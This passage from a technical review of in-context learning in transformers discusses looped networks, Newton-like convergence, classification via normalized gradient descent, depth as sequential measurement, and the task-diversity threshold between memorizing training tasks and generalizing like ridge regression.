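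Panwar and colleagues had only indirect evidence for this. Gradient descent on a regression loss approaches the best fit with more steps, several layers can carry out several steps, and the networks of Akyürek and colleagues came closer to the Bayes predictor as they got larger. Panwar and colleagues also cited a 2021 finding by Mingard and colleagues that networks trained by gradient descent end up close to a Bayesian predictor. That finding concerns ordinary training on a dataset, not a forward pass through fixed weights.

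None of these experiments compares gradient descent with the other procedures a shallow network could run. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma make that comparison only for a single linear attention layer, where they prove that one gradient step is the best the layer can do.

The hypothesis also implies that a large enough network should match the Bayes predictor even where no familiar algorithm computes it. Panwar and colleagues tested this with 12-layer networks on tasks with ten weights. The first weight was 3 or −3 with equal probability, and the other nine came from a standard Gaussian. The posterior mean is then a mixture of two predictions, one for each value of the first weight. The trained network's errors nearly matched those of the exact posterior mean, and so did its implied weights at every prompt length.

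It is unclear whether the hypothesis holds for harder tasks. Garg and colleagues had trained transformers on functions generated by small neural networks, and the results were close to those of gradient descent. Computing the exact Bayes predictor for such functions takes a lot of computation, so it is hard to say whether gradient descent is the best approximation. Panwar and colleagues also named decision trees as a case where the relation between Bayesian inference and gradient descent is unclear.

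### Running the same layer repeatedly

If depth sets how much computation a transformer can do, adding layers is an imperfect way to increase that computation, because each layer also adds parameters. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly, which adds computation without adding parameters.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*, trained looped transformers on linear functions, sparse linear functions, decision trees and small neural networks. The looped networks performed about as well as standard transformers despite having far fewer parameters. When the researchers ran extra loops at test time, the predictions settled at a good solution instead of drifting away. A convergent algorithm would behave this way, but the training method also encouraged this behavior by applying the loss after several different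 numbers of loops.

Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning?*, proved what the best looped network computes in a simplified case. Their network applies one linear attention layer $L$ times. The tasks have no noise. The inputs come from a Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma^*$ and the task weights from one with covariance $\Sigma^{*-1}$, so every input direction matters equally for the output. Most of the layer's entries are fixed at zero, and only a matrix $A$ and a vector $u$ are trained.

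If $u = 0$, each loop is a gradient step with $A$ as the matrix of step sizes. The step multiplies the weight error by $I - A\Sigma$, where $\Sigma$ is the average of $x_i x_i^\top$ over the examples in the prompt. According to the theorem, the training loss is lowest when $u = 0$ and $A$ is close to $\Sigma^{*-1}$, so the best looped network runs $L$ steps of preconditioned gradient descent.

This choice of $A$ would remove all the error in one loop if every prompt had exactly the expected covariance. Real prompts deviate from it, so some error remains after the first loop, and further loops reduce it. In a direction where a prompt's inputs have 80% of the expected variance, one loop leaves 20% of the error, two leave 4%, and five leave 0.03%.

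The theorem needs extremely long prompts. With $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, its condition is

$$\frac{8Ld^2}{\sqrt n} \le \frac{1}{2^{2L}} .$$

For ten dimensions and two loops, the theorem requires at least 655 million examples in one prompt. Even then, it allows $A$ to differ from $\Sigma^{*-1}$ by a factor of up to five. The allowed difference drops below 100% only at about 43 trillion examples. Gatmiry and colleagues also proved that training with very small gradient steps gets close to the minimum, but only for $\Sigma^* = I$ and with $u$ held at zero.

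Their experiments suggest that the result holds far beyond the cases the proof covers. With five-dimensional inputs, training brought $A$ close to the identity matrix for short prompts too, even for some with fewer examples than dimensions. In ten dimensions, a single layer looped $L$ times reached roughly the same loss as $L$ separate layers. Networks trained with two or five loops kept improving when run for more, including on prompts with a different input covariance.

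The improvement beyond five loops is good evidence for an iterative algorithm, because the training loss did not cover later loops. However, most of the layer's entries were held at zero, so training only had to find step sizes that make the algorithm converge.

Gatmiry and colleagues proved that, for prompts with an unfamiliar covariance, the error keeps shrinking with every loop as long as the variance in every direction is between zero and twice the expected amount. Above that limit, the error should grow with every loop, which researchers can test.

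Ott showed that the best shared matrix can differ from the textbook choice. For two loops in two dimensions with $\Sigma^* = I$, the matrix $A$ that minimizes the loss only scales the gradient when there are fewer than 15 examples, but also rotates it slightly when there are 15 or more.

A rotation can reduce the error left after two loops. Suppose a prompt's inputs have variance 0.8 in one direction and 1.2 in the other. With $A = I$, the first loop leaves 20% of the error in one direction and overshoots by 20% in the other, and the second leaves 4% in both. Adding a rotation of size 0.2 to $A$ moves part of each error into the other direction, where the second loop cancels most of it, leaving 0.16%. The best procedure for exactly two loops therefore differs from the one a textbook would recommend for running until convergence.

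Loops also have a statistical cost, which Tian and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Gains from Looped Estimation under Parameter Budgets*, worked out for estimating smooth functions in general, outside in-context learning. They compared looped networks with ordinary ones under the same limit $B$ on the number of trainable parameters. Leaving out logarithms, the error bound for $T$ loops and $n$ training samples has two parts,

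$$(BT)^{-a} + \frac{BT}{n},$$

where $a$ is larger for smoother functions and smaller in high dimensions. More loops let the network represent the target more accurately, but they also enlarge the set of functions that the data must choose between. If $a = 1$, the sum is smallest when $BT$ is about $\sqrt n$, and loops beyond that raise the bound.

With a large enough fixed $B$, the looped estimator's worst-case error tends to zero as data accumulate, while the worst-case error of every ordinary network within the budget stays above some positive level. The proof encodes information about the target function in a few real coefficients, and the loops decode it. The advantage presumably requires ever more precise coefficients as the data grow, which real hardware doesn't offer. The comparison is still of practical interest. Tian and Shen list ByteDance's Ouro models among the looped designs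 and cite reports that OpenAI's Astra also uses looping.

### Convergence faster than gradient descent

If training finds the best approximation that the layers allow, deep networks shouldn't be stuck with plain gradient descent when something faster is within reach. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, compared the predictions of successive layers with two methods, gradient descent and an iterative version of Newton's method. The latter builds up the inverse of $S = X^\top X$ by repeating

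$$M \leftarrow 2M - MSM$$

and estimates the task's weights as $MX^\top y$. Like gradient descent, it uses only multiplication and addition. On the two-point data, $S = 5$ and $X^\top y = 4$. Starting from $M = 0.1$, which is equivalent to one gradient step of size 0.1, the two methods give these weights:

| Further updates | Newton's method | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
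| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.797 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 0.79999 | 0.775 |

Each Newton update squares the relative error, while each gradient step here halves it. With this starting point, $k$ Newton updates give exactly the result of $2^k$ gradient steps. The two methods therefore pass through some of the same values, but Newton's method reaches them in fewer updates.

Fu and colleagues found that each middle layer made about as much progress as three updates of Newton's method. Gradient descent would need exponentially more steps to match this. The difference is largest when the examples give little information about some direction. If $S$ has an eigenvalue of 0.1 and the step size is 0.1, gradient descent needs about 460 steps to bring the error in that direction below one percent. Newton's method needs nine updates, or three layers at the measured rate. The trained transformers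 handled such ill-conditioned data, which is hard to explain if each layer takes one plain gradient step.

This is better evidence about how fast the networks converge than about which method they use. Fu and colleagues proved that a transformer can perform $k$ Newton updates with about $k$ layers, so their trained networks were roughly three times as fast as their construction. Other methods may also converge this fast, perhaps including the GD++ variant that von Oswald and colleagues matched to their deeper networks.

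In theory, transformers can also use Newton's method for other tasks. Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* that two linear attention layers can perform one Newton update for matrix inversion. Transformers with feedforward layers can also approximate a second-order method for logistic regression, a standard way to classify inputs into two groups. The number of extra layers grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy.

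### Classification, where more depth can lead away from the Bayes predictor

In regression with Gaussian tasks, a network that runs its algorithm for longer gets closer to the posterior mean. Classification is different. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, studied tasks where a hidden direction $\theta^*$ determines each label, $y_i = +1$ or $-1$, by the side of a plane on which $x_i$ lies. Write $z_i = y_i x_i$, so that a direction $\theta$ classifies example $i$ correctly when $\theta^\top z_i$ is positive. Their loss averages $e^{-\theta^\top z_i}$ over the examples, and its negative gradient divided by the loss itself is

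$$\sum_i \frac{e^{-\theta^\top z_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\theta^\top z_j}}\; z_i .$$

The fractions are softmax weights, so an ordinary softmax attention layer with one head can compute this sum exactly, and $L$ layers can perform $L$ steps of this normalized gradient descent. The examples that the current $\theta$ gets most wrong have the largest weights. For two examples with $\theta^\top z = 2$ and $\theta^\top z = -1$, the weights are about 0.05 and 0.95.

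Zhang and Cao then trained a single softmax layer to imitate one step of ordinary gradient descent, which does not divide by the loss. They proved that training still converges to the normalized version, with a step size of about $\alpha e^{\sigma^2/2}$, where $\alpha$ is the teacher's step size and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the inputs. The factor $e^{\sigma^2/2}$ is roughly the typical loss at the starting point, so the two updates agree on a typical prompt. The softmax layer always divides by the loss, so training could only adjust the scale. The algorithm a layer learns therefore depends on its architecture as well as its training target.

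Looping the trained layer gives a classifier whose direction approaches the maximum-margin solution, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest example. The gap shrinks only in proportion to $1/L$, where $L$ is the number of loops, so halving it takes twice as many loops. In regression, by contrast, each gradient step removes a fixed fraction of the error.

The maximum-margin direction differs from the Bayesian answer. Suppose $\theta^*$ is equally likely to point anywhere in a plane and the prompt has two examples with $z = (1, 0)$ and $z = (0, 3)$. Every direction between 0° and 90° fits both, so the posterior is uniform over this range and the best single guess is 45°. The maximum-margin direction is about 18°, because the second example is three times as long and so is far from the boundary even at a small angle. The posterior doesn't depend on the length of an input,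 because length has no influence on the label. On new inputs spread evenly over all directions, the expected error rate is 12.5% for a guess of 45° and about 17% for 18°.

On this prompt, loops that start near 45° would make the predictions worse. With many examples, the range of directions that fit them narrows, and Zhang and Cao prove that the looped network's direction approaches $\theta^*$. On short prompts, the difference could be used to distinguish a network that optimizes this loss from one that approximates the Bayes predictor.

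### Layers as successive measurements

So far, extra layers have meant further steps of an optimizer. Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, describe another use, which depends on the prior over tasks. They fix how much information a network may extract from the examples and ask whether spreading the extraction over several layers helps.

In their network, each layer computes $d$ numbers, each an average over all the examples in the prompt. With $L$ layers, the total is $M = dL$ numbers, called the communication budget. A one-layer network has to compute all $M$ at once, while in a deeper network each layer's averages can depend on the results of earlier layers. The accumulated numbers form a function vector, a compact summary of the task that the network can use to answer any new input.

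Raj and Reddy compare this to the design of experiments, where a scientist uses the result of one measurement to choose the next. Attention computes the averages, while the feedforward blocks determine which average comes next and, at the end, turn the function vector into a prediction.

In linear regression with task weights $\theta$ and standard Gaussian inputs, the average of $y_i x_i$ over a very long prompt is $\theta$ plus noise. A layer that averages $y_i\,(v^\top x_i)$ for a unit vector $v$ measures the component of $\theta$ along $v$, with noise of a fixed standard deviation $\tau$. After all the measurements, the lowest possible squared error is the posterior variance of $\theta$ summed over all directions.

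#### Gaussian tasks

With a Gaussian prior, the order of the measurements doesn't matter. Suppose the prior variance along one direction is $\lambda$. After a measurement of that component, the posterior variance is

$$\frac{\lambda\tau^2}{\lambda+\tau^2},$$

and the measured value doesn't appear in the formula. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\tau^2 = 0.01$, the remaining variance is 0.0099 whether the result was 2 or −0.1. The result shifts the center of the posterior but says nothing about where uncertainty is greatest, so it can't help to choose the next measurement. The best plan is to measure the $M$ directions with the largest prior variance, and one layer can measure them all together.

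Raj and Reddy trained three kinds of network with the same budget. Model A had $M$ layers that each passed on one number, and Model B had a single layer that passed on all $M$ numbers. Both had feedforward blocks. Model C was Model B without them. They trained each configuration eight times, on prompts of 4,096 examples. On Gaussian tasks, all three reached about the same loss.

#### Tree-shaped tasks

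To give depth an advantage, Raj and Reddy built a prior in which estimating one coordinate of $\theta$ shows where to look next. The coordinates correspond to the 255 branching points of a binary tree, which are arranged in eight levels. A task is a path from the root to one of the 256 leaves. Only the eight coordinates on the path are nonzero, and the sign of each determines whether the path goes left or right. Each weight on the path is 0.71 times the size of the one above it.

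A deep network can follow the path by measuring the root coordinate, using its sign to find the next point, measuring that one, and so on, with one measurement per level. A one-layer network can't use one result to choose the next measurement. If it measures single coordinates, seven measurements cover only the top three levels, which have one, two and four points.

It can do better by measuring all the points on a level with one combined direction. Only the point on the path contributes to the result, but its share of the combined direction shrinks as the level widens. The table compares the sizes of the two signals with the noise, which had a standard deviation of 0.1 in the experiments.

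| Level | Signal from the right point alone | Signal from the whole level at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Raj and Reddy estimate that the combined signal falls below the noise after about 2.8 levels, and the signal from the right point after about 5.6 levels. Depth should therefore start to help when the budget exceeds about three measurements.

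The trained networks followed this prediction. Model C matched the loss of the best linear estimate, which uses only the covariance of the prior and ignores the tree. Model B matched the best plan that Raj and Reddy could find for measuring everything at once, and model A beat it. Raj and Reddy found that plan by numerical search over a restricted set of directions, so a better one might exist, but the close match with model B makes a much better one less likely.

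Model A still fell short of simply following the path. Doubling the prompt length from 512 to 1,024 examples made no meaningful difference, and neither did larger feedforward blocks. Conventional linear and softmax attention had higher losses, and for them too the multi-layer network pulled ahead at about the predicted budget. (Softmax attention isn't bound by the same budget, because each head can return a different number for every new input.)

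Raj and Reddy tested whether model A's later layers depend on earlier results, which its lower loss alone doesn't prove. In model A, with eight layers, the keys determine what each layer measures. They ran the network on a prompt from one leaf of the tree, recorded the keys, and inserted them into a run on a prompt from another leaf, starting at a chosen layer. The loss rose sharply if the two paths separated near the root and the insertion started at an early layer. It hardly changed if the leaves were close together or the insertion started late. This is expected if the network follows a path down the tree, since keys for the wrong branch measure coordinates that are zero for the current task. They found the same pattern in a conventional linear attention network.

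This advantage comes from the prior, which here consists of 256 equally likely tasks. Model A approximates the Bayes predictor for this prior, and its layers search through the tasks instead of descending a loss. More steps of gradient descent on the squared error would not produce the same advantage. In very long prompts with standard Gaussian inputs, $X^\top X$ is almost a multiple of the identity, so a single step with the right step size nearly reaches the least-squares answer.

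### Inputs that vary from prompt to prompt

Depth can also help with Gaussian tasks when the input covariance changes between prompts, a benefit unrelated to the prior over weights. Raj and Reddy's long prompts all had the same input covariance. For that case, Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, also found one layer to be optimal under a Gaussian prior, but they showed that deep linear attention networks can do better when the covariance varies.

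Suppose the inputs are single numbers whose variance is 0.5 in some prompts and 2 in others. If all prompts had variance 2, one gradient step of size 0.5 would give the least-squares answer. With both kinds of prompt, any single step size is a compromise. A step of 0.8 leaves 60% of the error in either case, but flips its sign when the variance is 2. If each layer repeats this step, 36% of the error remains after two layers, 8% after five and 0.6% after ten. The extra layers help because no step size fixed in advance suits both kinds of prompt.

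A network with separate layers can do better here than a looped one. If the first layer takes a step of size 2 and the second takes one of size 0.5, the first removes all the error in prompts with variance 0.5 and the second removes all of it in prompts with variance 2. A looped network can't do this if its step size is a single number, because it uses the same step size on every pass.

### Stopped optimizers and other approximations

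A falling error curve is consistent with both an optimizer that stops early and other approximations to the Bayes predictor. The speed of convergence, especially in poorly measured directions, distinguishes them better. Fu and colleagues used it to reject plain gradient descent, although all the methods they compared converge to the same answer.

Repeating a layer is another useful test. If a network keeps improving beyond the number of loops it trained with, it probably runs a convergent procedure. If it gets worse, the result is less informative, because the network may still be taking gradient steps. In the example with two variances, both layers perform exact gradient steps, but repeating the first layer, which has a step size of 2, would triple the error at each pass on prompts with variance 2.

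For linear attention and Gaussian tasks, varying the depth may not distinguish the two descriptions. Gatmiry and colleagues proved that the looped network with the lowest training loss performs preconditioned gradient descent, so the same network is both "a stopped optimizer" and "the best approximation its capacity allows".

Changing the tasks while keeping the architecture fixed is more informative. A network that always does gradient descent on the squared error should run the same procedure under any prior, with only its step sizes changing. Raj and Reddy's multi-layer networks gained nothing from depth on Gaussian tasks, but with a tree-shaped prior they learned to make each measurement depend on the previous one. The capacity hypothesis predicts this change, because the best approximation depends on the prior.

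## Experiments that vary the number of training tasks

Researchers can also keep the family of tasks fixed and vary only the number used in pretraining. Garg and colleagues tried two values, 10,000 and 32 million weight vectors. Raventós and colleagues later tried many, up to about a million, and compared each trained network with two Bayes predictors, dMMSE and ridge regression. dMMSE averages the training tasks, weighted by how well they fit the prompt. The network behaved like dMMSE when there were few training tasks and like ridge regression when there were many.

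### The set-up and the measurement

Each task was a vector of eight weights drawn from a standard Gaussian. For a chosen number of tasks $M$, pretraining used a fixed set of $M$ such vectors. Every training sequence combined one of these tasks with 16 new Gaussian inputs and new noise of variance 0.25, so the network was trained on each task many times but never on the same sequence twice.

The main network had eight layers, 128-dimensional vectors and two attention heads. It trained for 500,000 steps with 256 sequences per step, or 128 million sequences in all. That is two million sequences per task with 64 tasks and about 3,900 with 32,768 tasks.

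To measure closeness, Raventós and colleagues gave identical prompts to the network and to each predictor and computed the mean squared difference between their answers,

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{KD}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(f(S_k) - \hat y_k\big)^2\right].$$

Here $S_k$ is the sequence up to the $k$-th input, $f(S_k)$ is the network's prediction, $\hat y_k$ is the prediction of dMMSE or ridge regression, $K = 16$ is the number of predictions per sequence, and $D = 8$ is the task dimension. They computed both distances on training tasks with new inputs and again on new tasks from the Gaussian.

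The risk identity of Wakayama and Suzuki gives two of these four distances a direct interpretation. On training tasks, dMMSE is the Bayes predictor, so $D$ times the distance to dMMSE equals the network's expected training loss minus the minimum possible loss. On new tasks, ridge regression is the Bayes predictor, so $D$ times the distance to it equals the same difference for the loss on new tasks.

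### From dMMSE towards ridge regression

With up to about $2^6 = 64$ training tasks, the network's error on those tasks was almost the same as dMMSE's, but on new tasks it did much worse than ridge regression. The Bayesian explanation predicts both results if the prior covers only the training tasks.

Above 64 tasks, the network's predictions moved away from dMMSE's and towards ridge regression's, on both training tasks and new ones. Raventós and colleagues showed this shift by gradually moving the weight vector from one training task to another and measuring the network's error on the tasks in between. At the midpoint, the network's error matched dMMSE's with 32 training tasks, was lower than dMMSE's but higher than ridge regression's with 1,024, and matched ridge regression's with 32,768.

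This drift is smooth, so it doesn't by itself mark a threshold. The researchers found one by keeping the list of tasks fixed and raising the batch size from 256 to 512 and then 1,024 sequences, which gives the network more practice on each task. More practice on a fixed list should bring the network closer to dMMSE, and with up to $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ tasks it did move the network away from ridge regression. The effect reversed somewhere between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks, and beyond that point more sequences per task brought the network closer to ridge regression, even on the tasks it had trained on.

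The task-diversity threshold is the number of tasks at which the effect of extra data reverses. Doubling the number of steps instead of the batch size gave the same threshold. Networks trained on the same number of sequences per task ended up behaving identically, regardless of batch size.

Raventós and colleagues observed the reversal itself. They also concluded that the smooth drift would sharpen into a sudden transition if the number of sequences per task grew without limit, but they extrapolated this from a fourfold range of data, or eightfold in a smaller network.

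### Why the result was surprising

Past the threshold, the network does worse on its training objective than dMMSE would, but better on tasks it has never seen. With $2^{15}$ training tasks and a prompt of 15 examples from one of them, dMMSE identifies the task almost with certainty, because even the next-best task fits the examples far worse. This gives dMMSE an estimated squared error near zero, compared with about 0.3 for ridge regression, which ignores the list of training tasks. The ridge error is larger than the noise variance.

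For a new task, ridge regression does better than dMMSE. In eight dimensions, 32,768 training tasks are still a sparse sample, and the nearest one is typically about 0.9 away. Returning it would give a squared error of about 0.8, against 0.3 for ridge regression. The network's agreement with ridge regression therefore can't be explained by dMMSE having become almost the same predictor.

The network may be unable to store so many vectors precisely, and instead store a blurred version of the list that happens to work on new tasks. Raventós and colleagues tested this by comparing the network with the smoothed form of dMMSE, using the Gaussian width that did best on new tasks. The network still did better from $2^{13}$ tasks onwards, so simple blurring isn't enough to explain its performance.

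They called the network past the threshold "non-Bayesian" because it departs from the Bayes predictor under the training-task prior. It is, however, close to the Bayes predictor under the true-task prior. This is surprising because the Bayes predictor under the training-task prior is the one that minimizes the training loss, and the network was trained on only a finite sample of tasks from the true prior.

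The result also holds beyond ridge regression. The threshold again fell between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks when the tasks came from a Laplace distribution. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same shift in linear regression and a balls-and-urns problem as the number of tasks increases.

### What moves the threshold

Raventós and colleagues repeated the experiment with other networks and task dimensions. A smaller network, with four layers and 64-dimensional vectors, had a lower threshold, between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks.

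| Change | Network | Effect on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| More weight decay, over three orders of magnitude | Eight layers | Lower |
| Wider vectors | Eight layers | None |
| Wider vectors | Four layers | Higher |
| More layers | Four layers | Higher |
| Task dimension of 8, 16 and 32 | Twelve layers | About $2^{14}$, $2^{15}$ and $2^{16}$ tasks |

Weight decay is a penalty that pulls the network's weights towards zero during training. It plausibly discourages the network from storing a long list of tasks. But past the threshold, networks with more weight decay were further from ridge regression than networks with less. Because the threshold exists without weight decay, the researchers suspected that ordinary training contains some implicit pressure of the same kind.

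The eight-layer network has about eight times as many weights as the four-layer one, and its threshold is also about eight times as high, which is consistent with a limit on storage. But widening the eight-layer network further did not change its threshold, which a storage limit alone doesn't explain. The researchers guess that capacity matters only up to a point, and that the eight-layer network is already past it.

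The threshold doubled each time the dimension doubled, staying at roughly 2,000 training tasks per dimension. The researchers also doubled the prompt length each time and raised the noise to match the stronger signal. By contrast, the list of tasks that dMMSE needs grows exponentially with dimension. In 32 dimensions, a typical new task vector has length 5.7, and the nearest of a million training tasks is still about 4 units away. With a million training tasks, the network stayed about equally close to ridge regression in every dimension tested, while dMMSE fell further behind as the dimension grew.

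### The moment of closest approach

One could object that the networks past the threshold simply hadn't trained long enough to reach dMMSE. Raventós and colleagues looked into this with the small network, because it is cheap enough to train for two million steps. Below the threshold, the network's predictions first moved towards ridge regression and later turned back towards dMMSE. The step $t^*$ at which they were closest to ridge regression followed a simple law for up to $2^{10}$ tasks,

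$$t^* \propto M^{0.47},$$

so four times as many tasks delayed the turning point by a factor of about 1.9. With more than $2^{10}$ tasks the law broke down. The distance to ridge regression kept falling until the end of the run, well past the step at which the law predicted a turn.

Training four times as long didn't change the threshold, which is evidence against the objection. It doesn't rule the objection out, because the learning rate fell to zero by the end of every run, and a network that has almost stopped changing has little chance to revert.

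The researchers also averaged the weights of two small networks, one trained on a finite list of tasks and one on a new task for every sequence, and measured the training loss of the resulting network. If the list had fewer than about $2^{13}$ tasks, its loss was much higher than that of either original network. With longer lists its loss was almost no higher, which indicates that the two kinds of training had led to the same region of weight space.

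### One task per dimension in a solvable model

In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024) try to explain these findings with a network simple enough to solve. It has one linear attention layer, with some parameters fixed at zero. Inputs, tasks and noise are Gaussian with no preferred direction. Pretraining finds the exact minimum of the squared error plus a small penalty on the weights. The dimension $d$, the number of examples per prompt and the number of tasks $k$ grow in proportion, while the number of training sequences and the number of weights grow like $d^2$. Parts of the derivation are heuristic, but simulations support them.

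Memorization was measured as the gap between the error on new tasks and the error on training tasks (new minus training). Letey (2025) points out in *Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention* that a gap of zero means a task gains nothing from having been in the pretraining set. Ridge regression has no gap.

The transition depends on how many directions the training tasks span. On a very long prompt, the average of $y_i x_i$ gives the task vector $w$ up to scale, so the layer predicts $x^\top \Gamma w$, where $\Gamma$ is a matrix learned in pretraining. The prediction is right for every training task $w_j$ if $\Gamma w_j = w_j$. Once there are $d$ independent training tasks, the only such matrix is the identity, which is right for every task. With fewer, the training tasks determine $\Gamma$ only on the directions they span, and the penalty sets the rest to zero. With 60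 tasks in 100 dimensions, a new task has on average 40% of its squared length in the missing directions, and the layer's prediction omits that part.

In the limit of very long prompts and very many training sequences, Lu and colleagues find that the gap is $1 - k/d$ when $k$ is below $d$, apart from a correction for noise, and zero when $k$ is above $d$. At a finite prompt length, the transition at $k = d$ is smooth, and the gap shrinks in proportion to $d/k$. The gap of dMMSE shrinks far more slowly and takes exponentially many tasks to close.

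The model therefore reproduces the threshold's linear growth with dimension, but its threshold is one task per dimension, compared with about 2,000 in the transformers of Raventós and colleagues. Their networks still behaved like dMMSE with 64 tasks in eight dimensions, or eight per dimension. The two thresholds also measure different things, since one is where a gap closes and the other is where extra data changes its effect. A linear layer below its threshold behaves differently from dMMSE. It has memorized a set of directions, so it handles any weighted sum of its training tasks as well as it handles the tasks themselves, whereas dMMSE would fail on most of these sums.

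Letey reports that a transformer with softmax attention and feedforward blocks also closes its gap much faster than dMMSE does. One likely reason for the difference from the earlier experiment is the amount of data. The theory assumes a number of sequences comparable to $d^2$, which is 64 in eight dimensions, but the earlier networks were trained on 128 million.

*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds the transition at $k = d$ even when the pretraining tasks are weighted toward some directions, and regardless of the test tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varies how much of the task space the training tasks cover, rather than how many there are. Its training tasks come from a cap on a sphere and its test tasks from the opposite side. In every dimension tested, the transformers succeeded on the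 opposite side once the cap reached about 120° from its center. Enough tasks from even a small cap span the whole space, which would suffice for a linear layer, but transformers evidently need more.

### Tasks with a shared structure

Real tasks often share structure, and a network that learns it may need fewer training tasks. Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026), in *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks In-Context*, studied tasks whose weight vectors all lie in a hidden subspace of dimension $r$, the rank. Their network is again one linear attention layer with Gaussian inputs, but with no penalty on its weights. They solved the model with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that includes a non-rigorous step, and checked the results numerically.

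The layer learns to average $y_i x_i$ and then project the result onto the hidden subspace. The transition now occurs where the number of training tasks equals the rank. The table gives the errors from the paper's formulas for very long training prompts. The settings are 20 training tasks in 40 dimensions, 6,400 training sequences, 160 examples in the test prompt and no noise. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1.

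| Rank | Training tasks | New tasks from the subspace | New tasks from anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| 30 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

With a rank of 10 or 20, the 20 training tasks fill the subspace, and the layer does as well on new tasks from it as on the training tasks. Above a rank of 20, the training tasks leave part of the subspace unexplored, and the layer does worse on new tasks than on the training tasks. The change at rank 20 is sharp only when the training prompts are infinitely long. At finite length, Takanami and colleagues found a smooth crossover. They saw no sharp transition in a one-layer softmax network, although they didn't try the long prompts where one would be most visible. In the last column, the layer that specialized in the smallest subspace does worst on tasks from outside it.

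Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026), in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, studied tasks in which the output is a nonlinear function of only the input's component along a hidden direction, for instance a linear term plus a squared one. They compared two networks with one linear attention layer each. The kernel learner applies a fixed nonlinear transformation to the inputs before attention, while the feature learner attends to the raw inputs and then passes the result through a learned nonlinear function. They analyzed both with the replica method, assuming without proof that certain quantities behave like Gaussians and requiring the target function to have a linear part.

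With 24 training tasks in 32 dimensions and 1.2 million training sequences, the kernel learner had an error of 0.037 on training tasks and 0.657 on new ones, while the feature learner had errors of 0.046 and 0.354. The kernel learner works in a space of 559 transformed features, which 24 tasks cover very poorly, so it memorizes the training tasks better but generalizes worse. The effect of a given number of tasks therefore depends on how the network represents them.

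When Gu and colleagues raised the number of training tasks from 24 to 192 in 24 dimensions, the performance gap between training tasks and new tasks narrowed gradually for both networks. The kernel learner got worse on its training tasks as it got better on new ones. A sharp bend appears only in their formula for very long prompts, where the feature learner's error on training tasks grows with the number of tasks until there is one task per dimension, then stays level.

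*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) solves the training process of a single linear attention layer as well as its end point. The layer's prediction is linear in its trainable weights, so the weights approach their final values exponentially, at a rate in each direction set by the curvature of the loss. With fewer prompts than weights, the loss is flat in some directions, and training without weight decay never moves the weights along them. The test loss rises during training when there are few tasks and falls steadily when there are many, which resembles the two kinds of learning curve in the small transformers. However, every prompt in this model has its own task, so adding tasks always adds data, and the model can't reproduce the experiment in which the list of tasks stays fixed while the data grow. Its boundary between the two regimes is also only a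 rough estimate.

### Which strategy, but not why or for how long

Comparing predictors at the end of training shows which one a network's answers most resemble. None of these solvable models explains why a transformer past the threshold doesn't use dMMSE, because a single linear attention layer can't compute dMMSE however it is trained. dMMSE weights the training tasks by exponentials of the squared errors, which such a layer can't produce. The models generalize because they can't compute dMMSE, whereas a deep transformer can use dMMSE and does so when there are few training tasks.

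The experimental results, including the effects of weight decay and the absence of a loss barrier, are compatible with several explanations. Ridge regression might be easier to represent than a long list of tasks, it might be quicker to learn, or training might get stuck in the region of weight space that implements it.

From the averages alone, we also can't always tell whether a network between the two extremes blends dMMSE and ridge regression or switches between them. If its answers are always halfway between the answers of the two, its mean squared distance to each is a quarter of the mean squared distance between them. If it copies dMMSE on half the prompts and ridge regression on the other half, the fraction is a half. But a network that blends the two and makes some errors of its own could have the same averages as one that switches.

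Measuring a network only at the end of training also doesn't show how long a strategy lasts. The small networks below the threshold came close to ridge regression and then moved away from it, so stopping the run earlier would have put them in the other category. The networks above the threshold might also move away after much longer training, although *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) hypothesizes that memorization never sets in beyond a certain number of tasks.

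## Experiments that follow the model through training

Below the threshold, the small regression networks of Raventós and colleagues came close to ridge regression during training and then moved away from it. This is transient generalization, in which a model gains the ability to solve unseen tasks in context and later loses it.

### A classification task with two solutions

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied the effect with images of handwritten characters. Each prompt contained eight labeled images and a ninth without a label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could find a match and copy its label. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead memorize the labels in its weights.

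The researchers used two tests to distinguish these strategies. In one, they randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to two characters in every prompt, which made memorized labels useless. In the other, they left the ninth image's character out of the examples, so only a memorized label could help.

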